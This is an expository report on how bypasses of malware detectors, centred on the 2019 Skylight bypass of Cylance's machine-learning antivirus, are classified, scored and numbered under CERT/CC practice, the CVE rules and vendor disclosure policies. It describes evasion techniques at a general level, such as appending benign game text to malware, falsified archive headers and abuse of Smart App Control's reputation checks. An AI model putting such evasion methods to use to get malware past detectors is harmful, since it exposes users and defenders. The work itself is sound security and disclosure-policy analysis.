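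Nobody had tested this, since Skylight examined only Cylance and CERT/CC reasoned from the similarity between Cylance's neural network and networks that researchers had fooled in facial recognition and self-driving cars. Spring and Householder acknowledged that they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such deception harder. The 2019 contest described earlier supports their guess, though results for commercial products tested since then have varied much more. CERT/CC named only Cylance as affected, so other vendors' customers got a general warning but no entry for their own products.

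The note lists "None" under CVE identifiers. Its CVSS section gives a base score of 0, but no values are filled in for the vector, the list of judgements from which the score is calculated. A reader could take the 0 to mean that the flaw was harmless, although the text above it describes an easy attack with a high success rate.

### Two versions of a government alert

On 2 August the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, drew attention to the note. In its email to subscribers, US-CERT's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), the agency warned that a remote attacker could exploit the flaw "to take control of an affected system". In the version now in the agency's web archive, CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability*, the warning is instead that a remote attacker "could bypass Cylance antivirus detection". The rest of the text is nearly identical, and the archived page has no explanation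 of the change.

The archived wording is the accurate one. An attacker using the bypass still has to get a file onto a computer and get it to run, perhaps by persuading someone to open an attachment, and what happens next depends on the malware. Taking control of a system is a normal consequence of a buffer overflow, not of a wrong verdict. Someone at the agency may have used a stock sentence to describe an unfamiliar kind of flaw, and a subscriber who read only the email would have thought that Cylance's software gave attackers a way into the computer.

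### The Russian entry

The flaw received a number, BDU:2019-03537, in Russia's national vulnerability database but not in the American one. FSTEC, the government agency that runs the Russian database, dated the entry 9 October 2019. The entry attributes the flaw to insufficient verification of input and describes attackers embedding "specially crafted code" in malicious files (FSTEC of Russia, 2019).

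Both descriptions fit an ordinary software bug better than they fit this case, in which the model gave too much weight to text added to the end of a file. The addition was plain text from a game, and it never had to run. Stricter input checking could help, and Cylance did add anti-tampering controls to its parser, but a file with extra text at the end isn't malformed.

*PT-2019-3396* (2019), a related record by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, includes the severity score that CERT/CC left out. It rates the flaw 7.6 out of 10 under version 2 of CVSS. The score's vector describes a highly complex attack over the network that needs no login and leads to a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The record also labels the flaw as remote code execution and mentions no fixed version, although Cylance had announced its patch in July.

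The score depends heavily on two of those judgements. CERT/CC thought that unsophisticated attackers could use the bypass, which suggests low complexity. Changing only that value gives a score of 10.0, the maximum. On the other hand, the record counts all the damage that malware might do after getting past the detector. If only the product's wrong verdict counts, as a partial loss of integrity, the score with low complexity is 5.0. Scorers therefore have to decide whether to include the damage from an attack that the detector failed to stop, and the CVSS vector has no field for recording that decision.

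### Publishing without notice

Skylight contacted Vice before it contacted Cylance. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called this "completely irresponsible" and thought Skylight had lost its credibility as a result. He wrote that one purpose of giving notice is to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, such as a bet against the vendor's shares, though he did not accuse Skylight of making such a bet. Cylance responded more mildly, encouraging researchers to "engage with us directly".

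Cylance did have a channel for reports. BlackBerry's *CylancePROTECT Vulnerability Disclosures and Policies* (2018) describes a bug bounty programme and thanks two outside parties for coordinated disclosure of two flaws in the same product. Both were ordinary programming errors. One let a computer's user gain full control of it, and the other affected certificate checking. The post discusses bugs in a "complex code base" and does not mention whether the company wanted reports of malware that its model missed.

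Skylight's main defence was that it had found a "passive bypass", not a flaw in the software. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the research was about the idea of relying purely on AI and that Cylance "just happened to be the test subject". Machine-learning researchers often publish attacks without warning anyone. Spring and colleagues call this custom "zero notification" and expect it to conflict with the norms of security work. Skylight's founders followed this custom in this case, although they were security researchers who said they were not experts in AI.

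The researchers' conduct weakens the defence. They withheld the name of the game and the list of text, and Vice reported that they did so to give Cylance time to fix the problem before criminals exploited it. That is the usual reason for coordinated disclosure, and it applies whether or not the problem is called a software vulnerability. Telling Cylance privately a few weeks earlier would have protected customers better without weakening the argument about AI.

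Withholding details limited the harm. Another attacker would have had to repeat part of the analysis, and Cylance changed its cloud scoring within three days. Skylight gave Cylance the technical information it needed, though only after publication. It released the remaining details at a conference on 7 September, 51 days after the first post, which was slightly longer than CERT/CC's standard 45 days. But Skylight reported that day that the home edition was still vulnerable, and home users are the least likely to have the other layers of protection that CERT/CC recommended.

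### The missing CVE identifier

The CVE system covered Cylance products. The 2018 flaw that gave a user full control has a CVE identifier, and NVD's *CVE-2018-10722 Detail* describes the faulty folder permissions that caused it and names the version that corrected them. The 2019 bypass also had a known vendor, a public advisory and a patch, but it had no CVE identifier.

CERT/CC had the authority to assign a CVE ID itself because, as Spring and colleagues explain, it is a CNA for cases that it coordinates. Cylance used the word "vulnerability" repeatedly in its post of 21 July and again in its statement to CERT/CC, accepting a label that the finders had rejected. The CVE rules issued in 2020 required CNAs to treat an issue as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one, but they came too late to govern this case. So did today's rules, which advise against assigning CVE IDs to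 most bypasses of imperfect detectors.

Neither CERT/CC's note nor Cylance's posts explain the missing CVE number. The best clue is a later discussion among CERT/CC analysts, which Spring, Householder and two colleagues described in 2020. It concerned a different note, on a weakness shared by many kinds of trained classifier. Several analysts thought such a problem belonged in a catalogue of weakness types like CWE. They pointed out that no vendor owned the algorithm, and that many organisations' policies require them to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, which they could not do when no real fix existed.

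Spring and Householder had already called the Cylance flaw an instance of "a broader category of weaknesses", so they may have reasoned the same way in 2019. That reasoning fits the Cylance flaw less well, because Cylance owned the model and had changed it. Perhaps nobody asked for an identifier, or one seemed unnecessary because the patch installed automatically.

Not every system received the patch automatically. The medical-device maker BD used CylancePROTECT on workstations belonging to at least nine of its products. In its *Product Security Bulletin for CylancePROTECT Bypass Vulnerability*, BD reported no known attacks on its products but was still checking Cylance's fix before approving it. It told customers who manage their own updates to install version 2.0.1534 or later. CERT/CC's note defines the affected products only as those from before 21 July 2019, and a vulnerability scanner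 that looks up version numbers can't use a date. With no CVE identifier to cite, BD referred its customers to Cylance's blog. Specialist catalogues of AI failures eventually recorded the case, including the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which lists it as AVID-2023-V004.

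## What the CVE rules say about bypassing a detector

Today, a researcher who found a bypass like the Cylance one would request a CVE identifier under version 4.2.0 of the CNA Operational Rules, in force since 25 August 2026. A CNA first decides whether the problem is a vulnerability, then whether to assign an identifier. In the rules, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation, and MAY a choice left to the CNA. Most of the rules relevant to detector bypasses are SHOULDs, so two CNAs can apply them in good faith and reach different decisions.

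### The definition of a vulnerability

The CVE Program's definition has two parts, joined only by a semicolon. The first describes weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability (whether data stay secret and correct, and whether systems keep working). The second describes conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", which is nearly the same as CERT/CC's definition.

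A detector bypass fits the wording about policy more easily than the wording about impact. It defeats the implied policy that malware should not run, but only the malware that runs afterwards reveals data or stops a service.

The semicolon leaves it unclear whether a vulnerability must satisfy both parts of the definition. Rule 4.1.2 helps a little. Under that rule, a CNA should not count a condition as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, but the examples of impact include any "violation of security policy", as well as greater access for an attacker and reduced availability. A CNA could therefore treat a policy violation alone as sufficient impact.

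### Inherently imperfect detection

Under rule 4.1.6, the ability to get around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not count as a vulnerability. (Exploit mitigations are defences that make bugs harder to use, such as loading a program at an unpredictable place in memory.) Exceptions include cases where the technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or where a particular implementation of it contains a specific vulnerability.

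The rule is not specific to machine learning. Signature scanners also miss malware, so bypassing one falls under the same rule as bypassing a neural network.

The exception for implementations is fairly clear when the fault is in conventional code. If a parser skips a part of the file that Windows will run, the vendor can find the faulty lines and correct them. The exception is much less clear for a model whose error is spread over thousands of learned weights. It is also partly circular, since it applies only if the implementation has a "Vulnerability", which is what the CNA is trying to determine.

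The rules don't define "fundamentally ineffective" or attach a number to it. They also don't specify which files to use when judging a detector's effectiveness. A detector can work well on the malware most customers encounter and fail badly on malware modified to evade it. Both exceptions follow the words "for example", so a CNA may recognise others.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authorities (CNA) Rules* (2018) and *CNA Rules v3.0* had no rule on detection bypasses. The program added one in version 4.0, which its board approved in May 2024, and kept the same wording in version 4.1.0. VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database, also lists the starting dates of the older versions on its *CNA Rules* page.

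| Version | In force from | Bypassing a detector | When the vendor calls something a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 January 2018 | No specific rule | It passes the test if the vendor also acknowledges a negative impact on security |
| 3.0 | 5 March 2020 | No specific rule | CNAs must count it as one |
| 4.0 | 8 August 2024 | Should not count, unless, for example, the product claims to detect a specific pattern and fails | CNAs should agree |
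| 4.1.0 | 14 May 2025 | As in 4.0 | CNAs should agree |
| 4.2.0 | 25 August 2026 | Should not count if the detection is inherently imperfect, with the two exceptions above | CNAs should agree |

The revision history describes the latest change as a clarification, but it could reverse some decisions about whether a bypass gets a CVE ID. In versions 4.0 and 4.1.0, the exception depended on what a product "explicitly claims to detect". That gave vendors a reason to advertise vaguely, because a company that promised to detect a named ransomware family might have had to accept a CVE ID when somebody disguised that ransomware. A company that promised to stop new threats in general had claimed no specific pattern. The current exceptions depend on how well the detector works and what is wrong with it. Failing to detect what the vendor claimed to detect is no longer a listed exception, though a CNA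 could still consider it.

### Rules that favour a number

Several other rules favour assigning a CVE ID. Under rule 4.1.1, if a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree. This is weaker than version 3.0, which made the owner's view binding, but it still matters whether the vendor calls a bypass a "vulnerability".

Under Rule 4.2.3, one of the few relevant MUSTs, a CNA must not base an assignment decision solely on the type of technology. The rule's examples include cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning. When version 4.0 introduced the rule, the CVE Program's secretariat told CNAs that "nothing is automatically out of bounds". The mention of cloud services also matters for learned detectors, because many run partly or wholly on the vendor's servers, and the 2018 rules excluded products that existed only as an online service.

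Rule 4.1.6 still applies despite rule 4.2.3. A CNA may refuse to assign a CVE number because all detection of this kind is imperfect, whether or not it uses machine learning, but it may not refuse because the flaw is in a model.

Under rule 4.2.2, a CNA that has found a vulnerability should assign it a number if the CNA has reasonable evidence, the flaw is or will be public, and the product is within the CNA's scope. The CNA should also disclose and number a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires anyone other than the CNA or supplier to act or assess their risk. The secretariat advised CNAs to lean towards assigning a number when a flaw is harmful enough and might become public, even if customers don't need to do anything. It added that each CNA still decides what "significant harm" means.

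Under Rule 4.4.3, a CNA that has made a reasonable effort and still can't reach a clear decision should assign a CVE number, so that people can at least identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus then forms about such issues, the programme has to consider changing its rules.

Rule 4.1.13 lets a CNA recognise new vulnerabilities, or new types of them, as circumstances change. Its examples are encryption methods that faster computers made insecure, and protocols that send data unencrypted, which people once found acceptable. A CNA could extend this to detection by arguing that a technique that was adequate when a bypass took an expert a week is fundamentally ineffective once automated tools can produce one for each new file. The rule is only a MAY, so another CNA could decline to make this argument.

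### How many vulnerabilities a model has

CVE numbers go to flaws that are "independently fixable". The 2018 rules defined this as a flaw that a vendor can fix without also fixing any other reported flaw, which helps decide how many numbers to assign. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software written in the Erlang family of languages, instead uses the phrase in its checklist to mean a flaw that a change to the product itself can remove. This reading helps decide whether a flaw deserves a number.

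Vulnerabilities in ordinary code are usually easy to count. Two overflows in different functions need two corrections, so they get two CVE numbers under rule 4.2.11. The count may be unclear for a model until the vendor tries a fix. If one researcher bypasses a detector by adding text from a game and another by adding text from an office program, retraining might stop both bypasses or only one. A CNA that can't tell should assign a single number. If the vendor's fix later turns out to be incomplete, the CNA may either reuse that number or assign a new one for what remains.

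When a vulnerability affects several products, those that share the vulnerable code must share a CVE number, and those that don't should get separate numbers. If the home and business editions of an antivirus program use the same model, for example, they would share one number. In practice, a CNA may not know whether the products share the code. CVE Find's *CVE-2012-1445* (2012) shows a single number for a file-parsing bypass in four vendors' antivirus products, with a note that it might later be split if the errors proved to be independent.

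Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality or specification. Each vulnerable implementation gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise, a single number covers them all. The rule suits a flawed network protocol well, but it would suit a training method only if a CNA accepted the method as a product or specification. That question is part of the wider argument over numbering algorithms and models.

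### Refusals and disputes

The rules give a CNA the first say over its own products, which they call a right of first refusal. In 2024, the secretariat urged every company to become a CNA "so they can control the message". Since August 2026, a CNA that accepts requests only on terms that restrict publication has effectively waived its right of first refusal. This could matter to researchers who report through a bug bounty programme with a confidentiality clause.

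The next step after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public. If it is, and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to have another CNA assign the number. This is often a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that no other CNA covers or will take. MITRE is one, and it accepts requests directly from discoverers when a supplier can't be reached or is unwilling to request a number, provided the claim is valid under the rules.

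If the flaw is still private and the vendor agrees that it is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign it a CVE ID, the finder can go to a CNA of last resort without a dispute. If the vendor instead denies that there is a vulnerability, as it would by calling the bypass a detection gap, the finder has to open a formal dispute.

The 2022 dispute policy published alongside the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025) gives a CNA three business days to acknowledge a dispute and five more to decide it, with extensions if needed. The losing party can appeal to the Root, then to a top-level Root, and finally to a Council of Roots, which may decline to hear the case. VulDB lists a new version of the policy from July 2025, so the deadlines may have changed.

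Under the 2022 timetable, a finder who had already published could get a Root's decision in about six days, while one who had kept the flaw private could wait eight business days just for the vendor to reconsider its answer. The numbering process therefore gives finders of a contested bypass a reason to publish early, which coordinated disclosure is meant to discourage.

Disputes also arise over existing records, and MITRE finds these more common than disputes before a record exists. If the parties can't agree, the record can stay in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an older guide, explains such disagreements by noting that "one person's vulnerability is another person's security hardening opportunity". Vendors don't always prevail. In one case the CVE Board discussed, a vendor CNA and the CNA that had reported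 a flaw disagreed on whether it was a vulnerability, and the reporting CNA eventually published the record.

### A bypass taken through the rules

Suppose an endpoint product uses a learned detector to block malicious files. A researcher publishes a way of adding harmless content to malware so that the detector misses 85% of the files it used to catch. The vendor publicly calls this a vulnerability and issues an automatic update. The vendor isn't a CNA, so an outside authority has to decide whether to assign a CVE ID.

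The authority begins with the security impact. It could reason that customers bought the product to stop malware and the bypass defeats that purpose. A stricter authority could object that the bypass alone gives the attacker no access. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's checklist could support either view, since it covers bypasses of "security mechanisms" but its criteria also include a concrete result such as code execution or access to data. A test of the whole product would help most in deciding between them. If the modified malware ran with every layer active, the objection is much weaker. If the behaviour monitor stopped nearly all of it, the bypass defeated a component but perhaps not the customer's policy.

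Under rule 4.1.6, both authorities would probably agree that the detection is inherently imperfect, but they could easily disagree about whether it is fundamentally ineffective. An 85% bypass rate means the detector offers little protection against anyone who knows the method. However, it still catches unmodified malware, and other commercial products have resisted similar additions much better. The answer depends largely on whether "the technique" means this vendor's model or the general practice of classifying files with a trained model.

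A test of the updated detector against fresh additions would be informative. If attackers could bypass each retrained version as easily as the last, that would suggest the technique is fundamentally ineffective. If the update held up well, the technique would look sound, but the case that the earlier version had a specific flaw would be stronger. A modest improvement would leave it unclear whether either exception applies.

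The cause of the error also matters. If the vendor explained that it had trained the model to give too much credit to one family of trusted programs and had since corrected this, an authority could reasonably call the error a specific vulnerability in an implementation. If the vendor had only added the researcher's samples to its training data and couldn't say what had been wrong, the update would look like routine handling of a detection gap.

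Rule 4.1.1 favours accepting the vendor's statement that there was a vulnerability, while rule 4.1.6 favours rejecting the bypass. Both are SHOULD rules, with no stated order of priority. One authority might defer to the vendor, which knows the product best and has little to gain from admitting a vulnerability. Another might follow rule 4.1.6, which was written for bypasses, and suspect that the vendor used the word "vulnerability" loosely. It could check by asking whether the vendor meant a vulnerability in the CVE sense. The vendor's update is weaker evidence than its statement, because under the 2022 dispute policy a patch does not prove that there was a vulnerability.

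If the authority does find a vulnerability, it should assign a CVE number, because the flaw is public, the evidence is good and the product is in scope. One number is enough for one method against one model. The automatic update doesn't change this, since CNAs should number flaws whether or not a fix exists. The update would have mattered if the researcher had reported the flaw privately and nobody planned to publish it. The authority would then have had to consider the potential for harm and whether anyone else needed to act. Some customers would need to, such as a device maker that has to approve each update before its machines install it.

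An authority that remained undecided should assign the number under rule 4.4.3. One that found rule 4.1.6 clear would never get that far.

On these facts, a CVE number seems more likely than not, mainly because the vendor asked for the bypass to be taken seriously as a vulnerability. If the vendor had called the same bypass a detection gap, rule 4.1.6 would probably have ruled out a number unless the researcher could show a specific cause. If the vendor had been a CNA, it would also have been the first to decide whether to assign one. The result therefore depends at least as much on the vendor's position as on the 85%.

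### The rules that applied in 2019

This does not show that leaving the Cylance bypass without a CVE number in 2019 was wrong, because the fair standard for a decision made that year is the 2018 rules. The provision that rule changes do not apply retroactively doesn't strictly cover this case, since it protects only existing assignments and published records, and the bypass had neither.

The 2018 rules had no exclusion for detection bypasses. Cylance had called the flaw a vulnerability, and its product was on public sale and ran on customers' own computers. A CNA that was unsure whether a report showed a negative impact was also supposed to continue towards assignment. All of this would have supported assigning a CVE number. But the rules also described vulnerabilities in general as weaknesses in "computational logic (e.g., code)" that vendors typically fix by changing code. That wording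 gave a CNA some basis for refusing if it thought the problem lay in what Cylance's model had learned.

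## Which detector bypasses have received CVE identifiers

Antivirus products were receiving CVE identifiers for missed malware by 2004, twenty years before the CVE rules mentioned detector bypasses. The current rules leave so much to judgement that past decisions may be a better guide to which bypasses get an identifier. Most of the bypasses that received one came from mistakes in ordinary code, though a few are harder to classify.

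### Parser errors

The headers in a ZIP archive give the size of each file inside it. In 2004 the security company iDefense reported that some antivirus programs relied on these headers even when someone had set the sizes to zero. The programs found nothing to scan, but the archive still opened on the user's computer. CERT/CC's *Anti-virus software may not properly scan malformed zip archives* (2004) says that a user might have to extract the contents before an attack could succeed, but still treats the problem as a vulnerability. Only two of the 16 vendors it lists supplied a statement. One was Finjan, which sold a web filter that could use other companies' antivirus engines. Finjan reported that McAfee's engine caught the archives but Sophos's did not.

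MITRE assigned CVE-2004-0935 to the error in Eset's antivirus program. According to NVD's *CVE-2004-0935*, the archive could still be opened on the target system despite its false headers, a detail that became important in a similar case 22 years later. A second number, CVE-2004-1096, covers the same error in a Perl module that some antivirus programs used to open archives, according to GCVE's *CVE-2004-1096* (2004). The two entries overlap, because the product list in INCIBE's *CVE-2004-0935* (2005) also includes that module and several other vendors' products.

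The largest group of CVE identifiers for detector bypasses came from the 2012 study of 36 antivirus scanners described earlier, Jana and Shmatikov's *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*. Each of its 45 exploits received its own identifier, from CVE-2012-1419 to CVE-2012-1463. The study divided the exploits into two classes. "Chameleon" attacks make a detector mistake the file's type, for example by taking an archive for a picture. "Werewolf" attacks make it misread the file's structure. Neither changes the malicious code, so the viruses that went undetected still exactly matched entries in the scanners' databases. An exploit counted as successful only if the detector caught the original file but missed the altered one, and the altered file still worked in at least one ordinary program.

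MITRE assigned the CVE numbers by exploit rather than by product. CVE-2012-1445, for example, covers products from four vendors and concerns a changed value in one header field of a Linux program. The study's results include more than 300 combinations of an exploit and a vulnerable scanner, each of which would have needed its own number if MITRE had counted them separately.

Jana and Shmatikov thought each error might be easy to fix, but they expected the problem to persist because they estimated that detectors and ordinary programs differ in thousands of ways in how they read files. Many formats are loosely specified, and every program tolerates damaged files in its own way. CERT/CC made a similar prediction about Cylance's model in VU#489481, which has no CVE number. The prospect of endless similar flaws can't be enough to rule out a number, since the 2012 flaws received CVE numbers despite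 it.

Chameleon attacks now have a counterpart against a learned detector. Google's Magika is a trained model that identifies a file's type so the file can go to the right malware detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that changing a few bytes made Magika send common types of malware to the wrong detector, and that the altered files fooled Google's production system. The effect on the user is the same as in 2012, but Magika's error is in what it learned, whereas an engineer could search the older scanners' lists of file signatures for the entry that matched too early.

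### Logic, lists and thresholds

CVE-2023-29147 covers a flaw in how a product identifies files, rather than in how it reads their contents. Version 1.0.11 of Malwarebytes' EDR product for Linux relied on inode numbers in some of its detection layers. Linux assigns these numbers to files, but they are unique only within one file system and can be reused when a file is replaced. An attacker could exploit duplicate numbers to get past those layers. The vulnerability database run by the security company Intruder lists MITRE as the source of the CVE identifier.

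CVE-2023-24934 is a flaw in Microsoft Defender's update process. According to SC Media, Tomer Bar and Omer Attias of the security company SafeBreach showed at the Black Hat conference in August 2023 that an attacker could make Defender ignore malware, flag harmless files or delete files that Windows needs. Microsoft had patched the flaw in April. The attacker changes the detector rather than the malware, so this isn't a detector bypass in the usual sense.

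Both flaws have a severity score of 5.5, but for nearly opposite reasons. The Malwarebytes score is based on a high loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality. The Defender score, given in Intruder's *CVE-2023-24934* (2023), is based on a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability, which is odd because the attack can delete system files.

Picklescan is an open-source tool that checks AI models saved in Python's pickle format, which can run code when loaded, for functions on a blocklist of dangerous ones. Before version 0.0.21, the blocklist did not include Python's package installer, so a malicious model could use the installer to fetch a harmful package and still pass the scan. GCVE's *CVE-2025-1716* (2025) credits the discovery to Trevor Madge of Sonatype, the software security company that assigned the identifier.

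Antivirus signature databases are also lists of known threats that are always incomplete, but vendors don't request a CVE number for each missing entry. The main difference may be how corrections reach users. Picklescan's list is part of its program, so adding an entry means releasing a new version, and users can learn from a CVE record which version they need. Antivirus signatures arrive continually through a separate feed. Even so, the affected versions of picklescan are slightly unclear, since Sonatype lists 0.0.20 as the last one and the NVD's product list includes 0.0.21.

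Of these cases, CVE-2025-62002 in BullWall's Ransomware Containment is the closest to a learned detector's mistake. The product counts the files someone has modified and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-62002* (2025), a logged-in attacker could encrypt a single file, possibly a large one, without triggering the alarm if the customer has set the threshold above one. CISA assigned the CVE identifier.

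BullWall's software worked as configured. Setting the threshold presumably involves the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms as it does for a trained model. CISA may have applied the exception then in force for products that miss a pattern their vendors claim they detect, since vendors of ransomware products claim to detect the encryption of files. The record gives no reason for the decision and lists no corrected version.

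| CVE identifier | Product | Assigner | Recorded weakness type | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2004-0935 | Eset antivirus | MITRE | "Other" | 7.5 |
| CVE-2012-1445 | Four antivirus products | MITRE | Permissions, privileges and access controls (CWE-264) | 4.3 |
| CVE-2023-29147 | Malwarebytes EDR for Linux | MITRE | "Other" | 5.5 |
| CVE-2023-24934 | Microsoft Defender | Microsoft | Missing authentication for a critical function (CWE-306) | 5.5 |
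| CVE-2025-1716 | Picklescan | Sonatype | Incomplete list of disallowed inputs (CWE-184) | 5.3 from Sonatype, 9.8 from the NVD |
| CVE-2025-62002 | BullWall Ransomware Containment | CISA | Improperly implemented security check for standard (CWE-358) | 4.3 from CISA, 8.1 from the NVD |

Picklescan's weakness type describes the cause of its flaw exactly, but BullWall's does not. BullWall's type, CWE-358, is for products that wrongly implement a check specified by a standard, and no standard sets how many files ransomware may encrypt before an alarm. A researcher searching the catalogue by weakness type for missed malware would find these cases scattered among unrelated flaws.

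The two pairs of severity scores reflect the disagreement that arose over Cylance. Sonatype and CISA each counted the wrong verdict as a small loss of integrity, while the NVD counted much of the damage an attacker could do afterwards. Both BullWall scores use the same version of CVSS, but the picklescan scores use different versions, so part of the gap between them may come from the formula. Under NIST's current practice, the lower score will often be the only one.

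### A number issued and withdrawn

In January 2026 CERT/CC began notifying 29 vendors of another problem with ZIP headers, which Christopher Aziz had reported. One header field records how a file was compressed. If an attacker falsifies it, an antivirus program may fail to decompress the file and so never examine its real contents. CERT/CC reserved CVE-2026-0866 for the problem.

Cisco was the only vendor to answer. In a statement dated 24 February, it confirmed that its open-source scanner ClamAV could not scan such archives. But it did not accept that this was a vulnerability, and called the report "a hardening suggestion" that it would consider for future releases.

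CERT/CC published its note, VU#976247, on 9 March, 56 days after the first notifications. The CVE record appeared the next day. Its original description, preserved in Tenable's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026), expressed uncertainty about how an attack would work. It stated that standard extraction tools "may or may not reveal the hidden payload" and that many products would still flag the archive as corrupted.

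After Aziz published a demonstration, CERT/CC tested the tools built into Windows and Linux and found that they could not open the archives, contrary to what it had believed. Common extraction programs stopped with an error, and recovering the contents required a custom loader, a program written to ignore the false header. CERT/CC rejected its own CVE number on 18 March, on the grounds that the technique did not bypass any security control, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026) records. The note remains online under a new title, CERT/CC's *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026), and now calls the technique an "obfuscation method", although one sentence comparing it with the 2004 case still calls it a vulnerability.

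The retraction seems right. An attacker who needs a custom loader must first get it running on the victim's computer. The loader could then unpack contents hidden in almost any way, including ordinary encryption, and no scanner can be expected to read every kind of hidden content. In 2004, by contrast, the user's own software did the unpacking.

An earlier case, CVE-2012-1443, helps show how much unpacking a bypass can require and still receive a CVE identifier. Jana and Shmatikov disguised a RAR archive as a Windows program, which damaged the archive, but the standard RAR program repaired it and extracted the virus. Archiving programs sometimes ask before making such a repair, but the researchers expected most users to agree. The criterion is therefore whether software the victim already has will recover the malware, even if it needs the victim's help.

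CERT/CC did not give the imperfection of antivirus scanning as its reason, although rule 4.1.6 would have allowed it to. Its reasoning also would not have excluded the Cylance bypass, because the modified malware in that case ran without a loader. CERT/CC still recommends that vendors' products alert customers to the malformed archives.

Cisco itself had given a similar flaw a CVE identifier earlier in February. Its Secure Web Appliance, which scans downloads for a company's network, mishandled certain archives that it should have blocked. Cisco (2026), which found the flaw while resolving a support case, assigned CVE-2026-20056, scored it 4.0 and released an update, even though the user still had to extract the malware and run it. The two decisions are compatible if users could open those archives with ordinary software, as the advisory implies.

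### How vendors sort reports

CERT/CC handled the ZIP report in public, but a vendor can often classify a report without anyone outside the company seeing it. Cynet, which sells an EDR product, is unusually explicit about how it classifies reports. Its *Proactive Security Disclosure* divides findings into "detection coverage gaps" and "product vulnerabilities", and reserves coordinated disclosure and patches for the vulnerabilities.

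In January 2026 a researcher told Cynet about a technique that its product had missed on a hardened Windows 11 computer. Cynet analysed the technique within 48 hours and updated every customer's detection. It classified the finding as a detection gap because it found no exploitable flaw in its software and no way to disable its protection. It also said the finding did not meet the criteria for a CVE identifier.

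The quick update protected customers better than a slow patch would have, but Cynet's statement does not include the technique or the affected versions. Although Cynet reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the gap, without these details customers would not know what to look for in their own records from before the update.

Larger vendors make the same distinction through their reporting channels. Palo Alto Networks, which is the CNA for all its own products, sends reports of a "product feature bypass (false negative)" to customer support and reports of vulnerabilities to its security response team. A bypass report submitted as instructed will therefore reach the security response team only if support passes it on.

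SentinelOne's *Report A Security Issue* lists "Agent Detection Misses" among the reports that its bug bounty programme does not accept. The programme also forbids participants to discuss vulnerabilities outside it without written consent, even after the company has fixed them.

Microsoft uses a different test to decide whether a flaw in Windows deserves a security update. The flaw must defeat the purpose of a security boundary or security feature, and it must be severe enough. Microsoft doesn't normally issue updates for bypasses of "defense-in-depth" features, which have limits by design, unlike features that should give robust protection. The policy's published lists include neither Defender Antivirus nor Smart App Control, a Windows feature that blocks untrusted programs, so researchers have to guess how the policy applies to these two products.

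A vendor can also encourage reports of missed attacks without calling them vulnerabilities. Elastic has offered bounties for bypasses of its detection rules if the researcher can reproduce the bypass and show that it has a significant impact. Bounties give researchers a reason to report privately even when a bypass won't receive a CVE identifier.

Two bypasses of CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor show how fine the distinction can be. In 2022 Pascal Zenker of the Swiss company Modzero found a way to uninstall the sensor without the token CrowdStrike requires. That flaw became CVE-2022-2841, according to PortSwigger's *Security researchers blast 'ridiculous' CrowdStrike bug disclosure practices*. In December 2023 another company, SEC Consult, reported that an attacker could suspend the sensor's processes. Either method could stop the sensor from working. By 2025 CrowdStrike no longer allowed the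 suspension, and SEC Consult concluded that the company had come to see it as a detection gap. Nobody had told SEC Consult about the change, which it discovered by chance during another assessment.

### Four weaknesses and one number

Smart App Control allows a more direct comparison, because the same researchers found both a code error and misclassifications in it. When a user starts a program, Smart App Control checks the program's reputation with a Microsoft cloud service. It lets known safe programs run, and allows unknown ones only if they have a valid digital signature. The Hacker News (2024) reported in August on several bypasses that Elastic's researchers had described.

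Three of them exploited the reputation system itself. Elastic's *Dismantling Smart App Control* explains that an attacker could use a trusted program, such as one that runs scripts, to launch malicious code. An attacker could also introduce a new program that looked harmless and wait for it to earn a good reputation, which took one of Elastic's samples about two hours. The third method was to modify parts of a trusted program that could be changed without affecting its reputation. Elastic suspected that Microsoft either compared files by similarity or used a machine-learning model that tolerated small changes to safe files. If it used a model, the error was much like Cylance's, because the model gave files too much credit for resembling trusted software.

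The fourth weakness was a bug in how Windows handled shortcuts. Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to downloaded files, and Smart App Control relies on it for some of its checks. When a user opened a shortcut with an unusual structure, Windows corrected the structure and removed the label before the security check. Elastic found samples on VirusTotal that exploited the bug, the oldest submitted more than six years earlier.

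Microsoft assigned CVE-2024-38217 to the shortcut bug alone. MITRE's *Windows Mark of the Web Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2024) gives its weakness type as "Protection Mechanism Failure" (CWE-693) and its severity as 5.4. CISA added it to the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 10 September 2024, the day the record appeared, and Microsoft patched it in that month's Windows updates. Under its policy, Microsoft doesn't normally patch Mark of the Web bypasses, but it allows exceptions. It may have made one here because attackers were already exploiting the bug.

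These four cases are only weak evidence that code errors receive CVE identifiers and errors of judgement don't. Elastic mentions reporting only the shortcut bug to Microsoft, so perhaps nobody requested identifiers for the other three. Microsoft would probably have refused one for the misuse of trusted programs. Its policy on a related feature, Windows Defender Application Control, excludes bypasses that use a program the customer's rules permit.

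### Errors that someone can point to

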